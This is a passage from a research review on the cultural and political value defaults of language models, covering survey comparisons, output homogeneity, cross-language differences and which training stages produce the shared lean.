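Zhang and colleagues used these positions to calculate that the models matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest scores were 0.60 and 0.55 (invented figures), a person at 0.90 and 0.50 would not count because the second score is too low. The other 59% of people were more traditional than all the models, more survival-oriented, or both.

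So the figure doesn't mean that a model gives 41% of users the answer they want. It also depends heavily on the lowest scores, since one unusually traditional model would have raised it. Matching has no upper limit, so a person far more secular than any model counts as matched.

The human data provide a strong null comparison. Twenty-one people picked at random would almost never all fall in an area that holds 41% of the population, even though Zhang and colleagues drew the area around the models. However, part of the contrast between models and people comes from the method.

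One reason people look more spread out than models is that each person answered fewer prompts. A person who saw 20 prompts saw about 14 on the two axes, or roughly seven per axis if the prompts were evenly divided. Each model answered every prompt, or about 21 per axis. Averages of fewer answers vary more by chance, so people would look more spread out even if their preferences were as consistent as the models'.

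The tasks also differed, because people chose from prepared answers and models wrote their own. Someone who would never write a religious condolence may still like one when offered it, and a model that didn't write one might also choose it from a list. People did write answers in a preliminary study, with about 200 participants per country, but Zhang and colleagues used that study to decide which values to test. Asking the 21 models to choose from the same prepared answers would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

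GPT-4o, which served as the judge, agreed with the researchers' labels for 80% to 91% of the prepared answers, depending on the language and the axis. These answers were deliberately far apart, so ordinary ones are probably harder to classify. On 120 comparisons from an existing collection of chatbot answers, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time on the vertical axis and 78% on the horizontal.

Random mistakes by the judge would mostly add noise to the result, but a consistent mistake would make all 21 models look alike. For example, the judge may well rate a reply to the bereaved user that never mentions religion as more secular than a balanced reply that does. A believer might agree with that rating, but the reply may also have left out religion just because it was short.

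Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival-oriented answers. Testing only in English would have made the models look more alike than many users find them.

On these everyday prompts, people differed a great deal within each country, but the two axes explained little of the difference between countries, which complicates the WEIRD label. The models therefore resemble one part of the public but not another in both India and France. A question about God would probably reveal larger differences between countries than one about travel.

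Sampling the same model repeatedly often doesn't produce the missing answers. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers to a prompt from one model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time, on average across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. They take this as a reason to use negatively-correlated sampling, in which a model generates varied answers together.

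### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Two assistants may also give answers that are nearly identical in content and wording, even on subjects that have little to do with values. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested for this by sending 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models, repeating each request 50 times per model. The paper describes 25 of the models in detail.

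The answers were compared using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

When one model was rerun, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some models from different companies and countries therefore give answers nearly as similar to each other's as to their own when rerun. When asked to describe a set of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

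It is harder to choose a baseline for these figures. Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary. Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, but a reader could easily mistake it for one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a more demanding comparison from the answers of 43 of the original models. They looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. One method of finding these pairs was to group the answers by their embeddings and pair answers from different groups. The other was to have Claude Fable 5 read answers to 15 prompts and label the main idea of each answer.

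| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' pairs | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by Claude | 54% | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 similarity threshold, so a high score is weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed the threshold about two to three times as often, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some real convergence remains.

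Even this remaining effect is weaker evidence about companies than it seems. In Jiang and colleagues' paper, the 61% describes answers from the same model, under a sampling method meant to increase variety, while the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models. For two different models, the closest available comparison is between their average similarity, 0.71 to 0.82, and the median for pairs with different ideas, 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar models are barely above that median, and the most similar are about 0.1 above it.

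Another statistic in the dispute does compare different models directly. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to one request, 50 from each of 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The count was about 8. It would be 1 if every model had a distinct style of answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if a model's identity made no difference. The models' answers therefore overlap but still differ by model. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

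The best-known example in the original paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as saying that the answers "form just two primary clusters", around a river and a weaver, though another version of the paper merely describes two prominent regions in a chart. When they had a model label the original answers, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In a new set of answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the claim of two clusters, but their results still show a high degree of agreement on one metaphor.

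The assistants may agree because people do, however. People have compared time to a river at least since Heraclitus, and models trained on human writing could have learned to make the comparison as often as people do. Researchers could test this by giving people the same request for a metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale with three prompts, but they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model, so they didn't use the results.

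### Agreement on facts

We can learn little about values from a river metaphor or an iPhone slogan. A test of contested claims seems more relevant, but models can agree on those claims simply because they all know the answer.

Dolan (2025), in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, reports a study by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia. Elon Musk's company xAI promotes its assistant, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" competitors. Rayner gave Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek ten statements that divide Americans, including opposite claims about the age of the Earth. He told each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant" and either argue for the statement, argue against it, or take no position.

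All five models gave the same verdict on nine of the ten statements. The exception was a claim about how quickly life is likely to arise on planets like the Earth, which scientists haven't settled. Grok agreed with the other models that human emissions are warming the planet and that Donald Trump is a chronic liar.

This is good evidence against the idea that Grok rejects mainstream science, but little evidence of a shared bias, since five geologists from five countries would also agree that the Earth is not 6,000 years old. The statements came in opposing pairs, so the ten amount to about five separate questions, and the instruction to rely on evidence would have made the models' answers more similar. The study is also a preprint, and Rayner has since accepted that its title, which asks how "woke" Grok is, doesn't fit what he measured.

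The statement about Trump is less purely factual, because "chronic liar" includes a judgement about how many false statements are too many. Fox News reported that, in an example Musk shared, Grok answered "No" when asked whether Trump is racist, while Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT declined to give a yes or no. An xAI spokesperson told the outlet that Grok 4.20 is "the only non-woke AI in existence". A company's chosen example isn't a test, but this one shows that assistants that agree about Trump's record of false statements may not agree on other judgements about him.

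In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft, Han and Liu gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek. The models' answers varied least on a question with a correct answer, which problems Amnesty International deals with, and most on whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy. Averaging over all 260 questions mixes factual questions with questions about values, and the factual ones will make the models look more alike in their values than they are.

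### Where values differ

The Economist put the survey to 25 leading models. The Why Evolution Is True blog post *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the article at length, and Tunguz describes its chart. Most models fell in the secular and self-expressive corner of the chart, generally farther into it than the Western countries there. But the models differed considerably. According to Tunguz, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are in almost the same place, as are Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash. The chart's two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, are at opposite ends of the vertical axis.

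The smaller models in Nguyen and Ahmad's test show the same pattern, and there too a model's nearest neighbour often comes from another country.

Grok is the main exception. According to the blog, it scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country. On questions The Economist took from a survey of American voters, however, Grok was as socially liberal as the other models and closer to the centre only on economic matters. Both results can be right because the vertical axis covers attitudes to God, national pride and respect for authority, and a respondent can value all three and still support same-sex marriage.

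The companies' assistants gave different answers to some questions. Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed, and DeepSeek disagreed outright. ChatGPT broadly favoured teaching children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok opposed it, and Claude set out both sides without choosing. The models all agreed on same-sex marriage. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, strongly disagreed that Taiwan is an independent country.

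The Economist found that the models' answers leaned Democratic by American standards. All but one model gave answers in favour of affirmative action for women and minorities. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, which was also the only one whose answers were socially conservative. The questions were in English, so this lean may not hold in other languages.

A model's answers can also change when its company updates it. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises tests in which The New York Times put the same ideological questions to Grok over time. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Economist found roughly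 the same mixture a year later. xAI could evidently move Grok away from its competitors, but not in the same direction on every issue.

Versions of Grok available at the same time could also differ sharply. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a November 2025 test in which several models rated the credibility of an ethnonationalist statement. Over 20 runs each, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 74.8 and never less than 70, while Grok 4 averaged 24.2 and never went above 40, much like the models from other companies. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance variation between runs can't explain the difference. Turning on the reasoning mode of the Fast versions lowered their scores to about 50, still well above the rest. Claims about Grok's views therefore need to specify the version and settings.

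### Language and company

Each of these comparisons uses a single language, usually English. Han and Liu varied the language as well as the model. They asked each model every question 300 times in each of English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, using the survey's own translations.

They compared the full spread of answers instead of the averages. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in two languages, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

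JSD = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if a model answers identically in both languages, and it reaches its maximum if no answer ever occurs in both. A model that always says "very important" in English and always says "rather important" in Chinese would be at the maximum, although the two answers are next to each other on the scale.

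The models answered most questions nearly the same way in English and Chinese, but answered a minority very differently. When Han and Liu charted each combination of model and language by how similar its answers were to the others', the combinations grouped more by language than by model. For example, GPT's answers in Chinese were closer to DeepSeek's answers in Chinese than to GPT's own answers in English. This fits Wang and Suresh's finding that which country's laws an answer assumed depended more on the language of the question than on which company made the model.

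Han and Liu also placed the models on one scale with about 6,800 survey respondents from the United States, Taiwan and mainland China. In each language, the four models' averages were fairly close together and clearly apart from the human average. This is some of the better evidence for a shared default across companies, because it includes a human comparison and Chinese models. But it compares the models only with population averages, and a group of unusually liberal Taiwanese might also be far from the Taiwanese average.

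Han and Liu asked fewer questions in simplified Chinese because they left out the sensitive ones that the original survey didn't ask people in mainland China. American and Chinese models might disagree most on those questions, as they did about Taiwan in The Economist's test, so the models may look more alike in simplified Chinese than they are.

### Whether this is a Silicon Valley cluster

Models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral fall on the same side of the map as GPT-4o and Claude, and some of them are closer to GPT-4o than Claude is. Grok, which is American, is the one that differs from the rest on religion and authority. The label "Silicon Valley cluster" therefore doesn't fit the data if it means the models built there, but it could also mean that the shared lean reflects the values of the people who build them.

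A different questionnaire also produced groups that cross national lines. A researcher interviewed for Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots* says that in February 2025, answers from Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek emphasised following rules, while those from other assistants emphasised independence in thought and action. These models are now old, and she warns that newer ones may differ. But the companies' locations do not easily explain why an American, a French and a Chinese model fell into the same group.

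The second meaning fits the evidence better. The models resemble American Democrats more than Republicans, and many people who work in technology may have similar views, but so do many people elsewhere. The Logic reports that the company Transformer Lab expected to find American values when it compared GPT, Claude Opus, Grok, Llama and Qwen, but its results suggested that the models might be spreading Canadian values. Naming a nearest country has the usual weaknesses, and Canada and the United States are both WEIRD, but the result still doesn't fit well with a description based on one region of California.

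None of these studies surveyed people in Silicon Valley. To test the second meaning, researchers could give the questionnaire to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to graduates of similar age and income in Toronto, Paris and São Paulo. If the models were no closer to the staff than to the other graduates, "educated and liberal" would describe them better. For now, "a shared lean towards self-expression, strongest in English" describes most of the models, including most of the Chinese ones, without attributing their values to a particular group.

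## Finding where in training the defaults arise

American, French and Chinese companies train their models separately, yet most of the models share a cultural bias, so the cause is probably something the companies have in common. The table lists six possible causes in roughly the order they could affect a model, and gives a result that would favour each one over the others.

| Candidate source | Result that would point to it |
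|---|---|
| Training text | Base models already show the default, and it changes with the mix of languages or sources |
| The language the model computes in | Pushing the internal computation away from English changes answers about values, with the prompt and the training unchanged |
| Example answers | The default appears or strengthens between the base model and the version trained on examples |
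| Raters and their instructions | The default changes when people in another country, or with other instructions, rate the same answers |
| Written principles | Changing one principle and retraining changes the answers it covers and few others |
| Other models' outputs | A model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's defaults, including unusual ones |

Companies don't publish experiments like these on their leading assistants, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models that anyone can download. Researchers can sometimes compare copies of these models saved at different points in training. The possible causes can also combine, for instance if the training text contains many outlooks and later training favours one of them.

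### Training text

Over 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, according to *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026). No such figure exists for many newer models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares models' answers with those of American and Chinese participants, notes that Meta and DeepSeek don't reveal their training data, although both present themselves as open. OpenAI hasn't even released the number of layers in its models.

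The best public substitute is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists each language's share of a 2025 snapshot. Some of those figures are below.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8 |
| Russian | 253 | 6.1 |
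| German | 134 | 6.0 |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2 |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2 |
| Spanish | 558 | 4.4 |
| Indonesian | 252 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 335 | 0.65 |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19 |
| Swahili | 87 | 0.01 |

Hindi has almost five times as many speakers as Japanese but about one twenty-seventh as much text in the archives developers draw on for training. Developers filter and reweight that text, so a given model's training data may have different proportions.

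If the slant comes from the pretraining text, a base model should show it before any post-training. Johnson and colleagues looked for it in an early GPT-3 in 2021. They asked the model to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. It presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because the drafters had already negotiated the wording across cultures.

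This is good evidence that training text alone can produce an American slant. But the researchers chose and interpreted the cases themselves, and they noticed the model improving between rounds of testing, so OpenAI may have been changing it. The slant also differs from the one that value surveys find in assistants today, because suspicion of gun control is typical of American conservatives, who are not near the secular, self-expressive corner of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

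Training text also affects what a model knows. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) found that models did better on questions drawn from English Wikipedia articles, or from knowledge that had spread into English, than on other questions. The paper acknowledges that the questions without an English source may simply have been harder.

But a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the defaults. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared answers from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with documented behaviour in 75 countries. When the prompt contained no supporting evidence, the models' open-ended answers matched behaviour in the five English-speaking countries better than in the other 70, by 22 to 26 percentage points. In multiple choice, the gap was 11 points for Qwen and 8 for Llama, while Gemma did slightly better on the other countries. Guessing probably narrows the gap in multiple choice, but the models often recognised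 a local behaviour that they didn't produce on their own, so they had evidently learned about it from their training text.

A high share of English in the training data doesn't explain differences between models from one company either. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* attributes answers that impose English-speaking culture on questions in other languages to English training data. Of the GPT models it tested, GPT-4 did this the most and the older text-davinci-003 did it the least. Unless OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a larger share of English text, something else caused the difference.

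### The language a model computes in

Barkin attributed the individualist advice he got in Indonesian partly to models reasoning internally in English. Researchers have looked for this reasoning inside the models with a technique called the logit lens. A model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer revises a long list of numbers. The model normally converts only the last list into a word, but researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier lists to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

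*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) reported the first evidence that a model prompted in another language goes through English before answering. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, then used the logit lens on sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of the meaning, the models produced something close to the English word before the word in the target language. The researchers also steered the output by changing the numbers in the middle layers, and this worked better when they calculated the change from English text than from text in the prompt's language. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like numbers affect the output. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues also found that multilingual models often default to English internally.

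The language a model uses internally seems to depend on its training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) examined Swallow, a model with extra training on Japanese text, and LLM-jp, a model trained on two languages from the start. Both used Japanese internally when they processed Japanese, and a mixture of two languages when they processed French or Chinese. English-like computation may therefore be one way that English training text produces the defaults, rather than a separate cause.

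None of these experiments measured values. A model that represents something like "family" before producing *keluarga* may still have learned what Indonesians associate with *keluarga*. The middle layers could also contain concepts that belong to no language but are nearest to English words, rather than English itself. *Do Llamas Work in English?* treats how to tell the difference as an open problem.

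Answers change with the language of the prompt, which counts against any strong version of Barkin's explanation. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that when models' answers in other languages were translated into English, the cultural context of the original language remained. American models also largely stopped assuming American law when Wang and Suresh asked them in Chinese. A direct test would steer a model's middle layers away from English while it answers the map's ten questions in Indonesian, and check whether its position on the map changes.

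### Which country a model picks when none is named

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested defaults by letting models choose the country. They used GPT-5.1 to help write 1,320 questions on 66 subtopics, from religion to trade, and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. One question asked the model to choose a place and briefly say what values shape family life there. Eight models answered each question. GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five countries that each answer referred to. The researchers checked its work on 264 answers in four languages and found it 98% accurate.

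The second column below gives references to countries where the prompt's language is official, as a share of the questions. The last two columns exclude those references.

| Model | Countries of the prompt's language (%) | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 2,701 | 1,074 |
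| Command R | 43 | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73 | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 71 | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69 | 2,104 | 1,006 |

The models mostly picked a country that fits the language. Among the rest, Japan had 13,261 mentions and the United States 9,518, while India and China had fewer than 4,000 each.

These totals exaggerate Japan's lead. Japan's total includes 2,893 mentions in answers to English prompts, but the American total excludes English prompts. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan leads by only 10,368 to 8,782, and each country is ahead in 11 of them. The United States tends to lead in languages with little text online, such as Hausa and Amharic. The claim in the paper's title, that all models are obsessed with Japanese culture, is therefore too strong. Still, the models named Japan more often than the United States even in English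 (2,893 times against 2,028), which we would not expect if they simply defaulted to American culture.

Japan is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, but it isn't Western. Its prominence fits the evidence from Qi and colleagues that a country's wealth predicts a model's closeness to it better than being Western does. But Germany is rich too, and the models named it only 2,122 times. The amount of text in a country's language doesn't explain the pattern either. Russian makes up more of Common Crawl than Japanese does, yet the models named Russia 755 times, about one-eighteenth as often as Japan.

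The task itself may explain much of this. A person who has to pick a place and describe its traditional dances may well choose one known for its traditions, and much English-language writing presents Japan that way. Choosing Japan as an *example* of a culture is different from taking its customs for granted. Tests that don't ask for an example tend to put English-speaking countries first:

- *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) had models guess which country a universally true statement described. They chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya and 2.7 times as often as the runner-up.
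- In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 33.1% of answers to prompts with no explicit culture were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom.
- In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among answers from 12 cultures with no information about the user. The British and American answers got about 35% of the choices, roughly twice their share if the models had chosen evenly.

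People also often choose Asian countries when asked to name a country. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and models picked a successful country to write about. Between 57% and 100% of the models' choices were Asian, compared with 47% of the people's. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so people may share some of the models' preference for Japan.

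Frequent mentions of Japan don't imply a Japanese outlook, either. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found that models had trouble matching Japanese survey answers even when told to answer for Japan. In *WikiOriginQA*, GPT-5 missed 79 of 108 questions drawn from Japanese. When models mention Japan, they may be drawing mostly on what foreigners have written about it.

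### Before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families with their post-trained versions to find out when the preference arises. They tested the models only in English. The base models mentioned the United States often, but also India, China and several European countries. After post-training, mentions of the United States and Japan rose sharply, and most other countries were mentioned less.

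The researchers used normalized entropy to measure how evenly the mentions were spread. It is 1 if a model names all its countries equally often and 0 if it names only one. They say this fell for every model, but their table shows a slight rise for the smaller Gemma model, from 0.70 to 0.71. Six of the eight models named more countries after post-training, which the normalization partly hides. Assuming the researchers normalized in the usual way, dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of countries named, we can convert the score to an equivalent number of equally common countries, the measure Wright and colleagues used for claims. This number falls from about 43 to 29 for the larger Llama model but rises from about 29 to 40 for the larger Gemma model. Post-training therefore seems to narrow the choice of countries in most of these families but not in Gemma.

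The OLMo models help to separate the stages, because their developers also released the version trained only on example answers.

| Model | Base | After example answers | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In all four, most of the drop in spread came with the example answers, before any training on preferences. This suggests that the examples contributed more to it than the raters did. But a base model is trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so an instruction to choose one place may have little effect on it, and its wider spread could partly be noise.

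Mor-Lan and colleagues controlled for this by showing base and post-trained models the same three worked examples before each question. They measured American bias as the share of answers that contain the American fact, minus the share expected by coincidence, since other countries can have the same fact (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21). Across 32 models, the American fact appeared in 50% of answers in languages other than English, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. The bias was higher after post-training in every model family they compared.

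Post-training may increase American bias by making models list more answers per question, presumably because developers reward thoroughness. One of the extra answers is often the American one. For example, a Korean asking for the international dialling code gets +82 along with +1 for the United States. The rise in the number of answers correlated at .95 with the rise in American bias.

The scoring method makes the finding less alarming, because the score rises whenever an answer includes the American fact, even as the third item in a correct list. On average, 17.5% of responses added the American fact to the local one, while only 6.5% replaced the local fact with it. Post-training also reduced the tendency to favour one country among those that share a language. Always including the United States in a list is still a default, but it differs from advising an Indonesian to cut off his relatives.

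The training stage also matters for political questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rozado in which most conversational models leaned left, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. This fits the idea that training on web text alone wouldn't put a model in the tolerant corner of the map. However, a base model that answers a questionnaire almost at random would also score near the centre, so its neutrality may not be a political position.

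### Example answers, raters and reused outputs

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed four small chat models through post-training: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. They compared the models' answers to 245 opinion questions with survey results from seven countries. Post-training moved all four models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. It made no clear difference relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. These models have only 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the result is mainly useful for what it suggests about post-training.

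People rated answers for Llama 2 Chat, while GPT-4 rated them for the other three models. All four models shifted the same way, so the shift doesn't depend on having human raters at this stage. But people had rated answers for OpenAI's models earlier, so GPT-4 could have passed on those raters' preferences.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of training on example answers from the effect of training on ratings. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and tried to guess the secret word. The base models did about equally well with all three groups. Training one of them on example answers raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for Americans, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Later preference training, which uses ratings, had much less effect. The experiment measures comprehension, not values, but as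 in the OLMo models, most of the change came from training on example answers.

The example answers were mostly in English, which made up 99.9% of the set used for Zephyr and 86.9% of the set used for Tülu 2. The other languages in Tülu 2's set were included by accident, mainly through a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They probably explain why Tülu 2 improved in most of the non-English languages tested.

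Ryan and colleagues also tested Starling's reward model, a program that learns from ratings and then scores answers in place of the raters. It scored 99.4% of other countries lower than the United States on a set of questions from Reddit, but the chat model trained with it didn't seem to acquire this bias. Bias in a company's ratings or reward model therefore doesn't prove that its assistant's answers are biased, and the answers have to be tested separately.

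In Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), Ryan says that the people who label the data are often from Southeast Asia, so the common explanation that the raters are Westerners is often wrong. If the raters' own values determined the default, we might expect advice closer to what Barkin's Indonesian friend wanted to hear. The company's instructions may matter more than the rater's background, or raters may reward what they think an American customer would like. Comparing raters in Manila and Boston who have the same instructions, and then raters in Manila who have different instructions, would separate these possibilities.

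Training on other models' outputs could explain why models from different companies are alike. GPT-4 wrote some of the example answers for these open models and rated their later answers. *Made-in China* suggests that Chinese companies may likewise have trained smaller models on the outputs of larger American ones, and that the smaller models absorbed the larger ones' values. This is plausible but hard to check because companies keep their training data secret. It also doesn't explain where the first model's values came from.

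### Written principles

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" for its models. Anyone can search these documents for Western ideas, but they show what a company intends rather than what training achieved. A document could commit a model to neutrality while the example answers used in training taught it something else.

The shared bias doesn't seem to depend on written principles. Ryan and colleagues describe Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr as post-trained on example answers and ratings, with no separate stage for a written constitution, and these models still moved towards American opinion. However, OpenAI's guidelines may have reached them through GPT-4.

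A company's principles are more likely to explain the differences between companies' models than the defaults they share. In The Economist's test, Claude set out both sides of a question about teaching gender identity, while ChatGPT took a side. The two companies' policies on controversial topics could easily produce that difference. A survey of the finished model, such as Pourdavood's, can't isolate the effect of Claude's constitution, because that would require a version of Claude trained without it, which only Anthropic can make. Training one copy of a model on a company's principles and another on principles chosen by the public would come much closer to isolating their effect.

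### Models from China and the Arab world

Chinese models do not seem to lean towards Chinese values, as they would if the developer's country determined the default. In *Made-in China*, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and a Chinese developer, a Chinese identity in the prompt and Chinese-language questions each reduced this only slightly. Luther and Brown tested eight models, including two from DeepSeek, and found that most favoured the United States when the prompt named no culture. In *DiSCo*, DeepSeek V3.2 had the most concentrated default of the six models.

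There is less evidence from Arabic. AceGPT has no position on the map because of its refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad cite work by Naous and colleagues in which even models trained only on Arabic tended towards Western cultural references when prompted in Arabic. That would be hard to attribute to English text, unless the Arabic text contained a lot of translated or Western material. Falcon 3, from an institute in Abu Dhabi, had almost no American bias in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test. It might be more balanced, but a model that gives few usable answers would also score low, and the test didn't include Arabic.

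Models of different origin may end up in similar positions because they share data or methods, or merely because they respond to the test in the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the positions reflect the survey at least as much as the training text. They make a good point about exact coordinates, but the survey can't be the only cause of the general lean, because Luther and Brown found it with a different questionnaire and Mor-Lan and colleagues found it with open questions about facts.

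### Explanations that remain open

These results best fit the explanation that a model learns many outlooks from web text, with American ones overrepresented, and that training on example answers then makes one of them the assistant's default. This would account for base models that sound American on guns, assistants that sound liberal on surveys, and models that recognise local customs but don't mention them. It remains a guess, because the studies of training stages measured other things: which countries and facts models mention, English comprehension, and the opinions of small models. None of them tracked how advice on family life changes from one stage to the next.

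Of the alternative explanations, the model's internal use of English has the least support as an independent cause. No one knows how much raters' nationality matters, or how much of one company's model output ends up in another's training data. The effects of shared text and shared training methods are especially hard to separate because nearly every developer uses both. Researchers could separate them by training one model mostly on Indonesian text with the usual English example answers, and another on the usual text with example answers written by Indonesians.

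An easier first step would be to give Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas to all three versions of the existing OLMo models, written as letters to an advice column so that the base model can continue them naturally. If the base model's replies vary widely and the later versions consistently tell the eldest child to take the job abroad, the example answers are the likely cause. If the base model already gives that advice nearly every time, the likely cause is the text it was trained on.

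## Deciding when a shared default is harmful and what should replace it

Whether a default is harmful depends on the alternative. A developer can't decide whether to change it just by knowing which stage of training produced it or where it falls on a map of values. For example, ChatGPT's suggestion that an Indonesian man consider cutting off his relatives may be worse than the advice a sensible uncle would have given him. But if the relatives were violent, the suggestion may be better than no advice.

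A default can cause harm in at least five ways. For most of them, the evidence that the mechanism exists is stronger than the evidence that it has harmed anyone.

| Route | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that people end up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that doesn't suit the user | Moderate: several assistants give individualist advice, as rated by other models | One second-hand story |
| Low rankings for poor countries | Good for one older model that had to choose | Not measured |
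| Writing that drifts towards Western norms | Moderate: one small experiment | Weak |
| Less variety across a society | Moderate, from short experiments | Weak |
| Errors that coincide | Strong in theory, partial for cultural defaults | Weak |

### Advice and decisions

The audit of ten personal dilemmas measured how individualist the assistants' advice was, but it didn't follow anyone who acted on the advice. A better study would recruit people with real family disputes, give half of them the default advice and the other half an alternative, and ask both groups months later what had happened in the dispute and whether they regretted anything.

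Some evidence suggests that models can change what people think. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes experiments in which people wrote about social media with help from a model that researchers had set up to favour or oppose it. Participants tended to adopt the model's position in their writing, and their own opinions shifted in a later survey. But that model was deliberately one-sided, and an opinion about social media is easier to change than a relationship with one's parents. The risk is probably greatest for users who, unlike Barkin's friend, don't notice that the advice is foreign.

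### Rankings of countries

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. They asked questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and instructed the model to pick one. The 311 comparisons ranged in subject from safety to bread. For each comparison of 197 countries, they asked about every pair in both orders, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries. For each pair, a country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose its rival both times, and otherwise scored zero.

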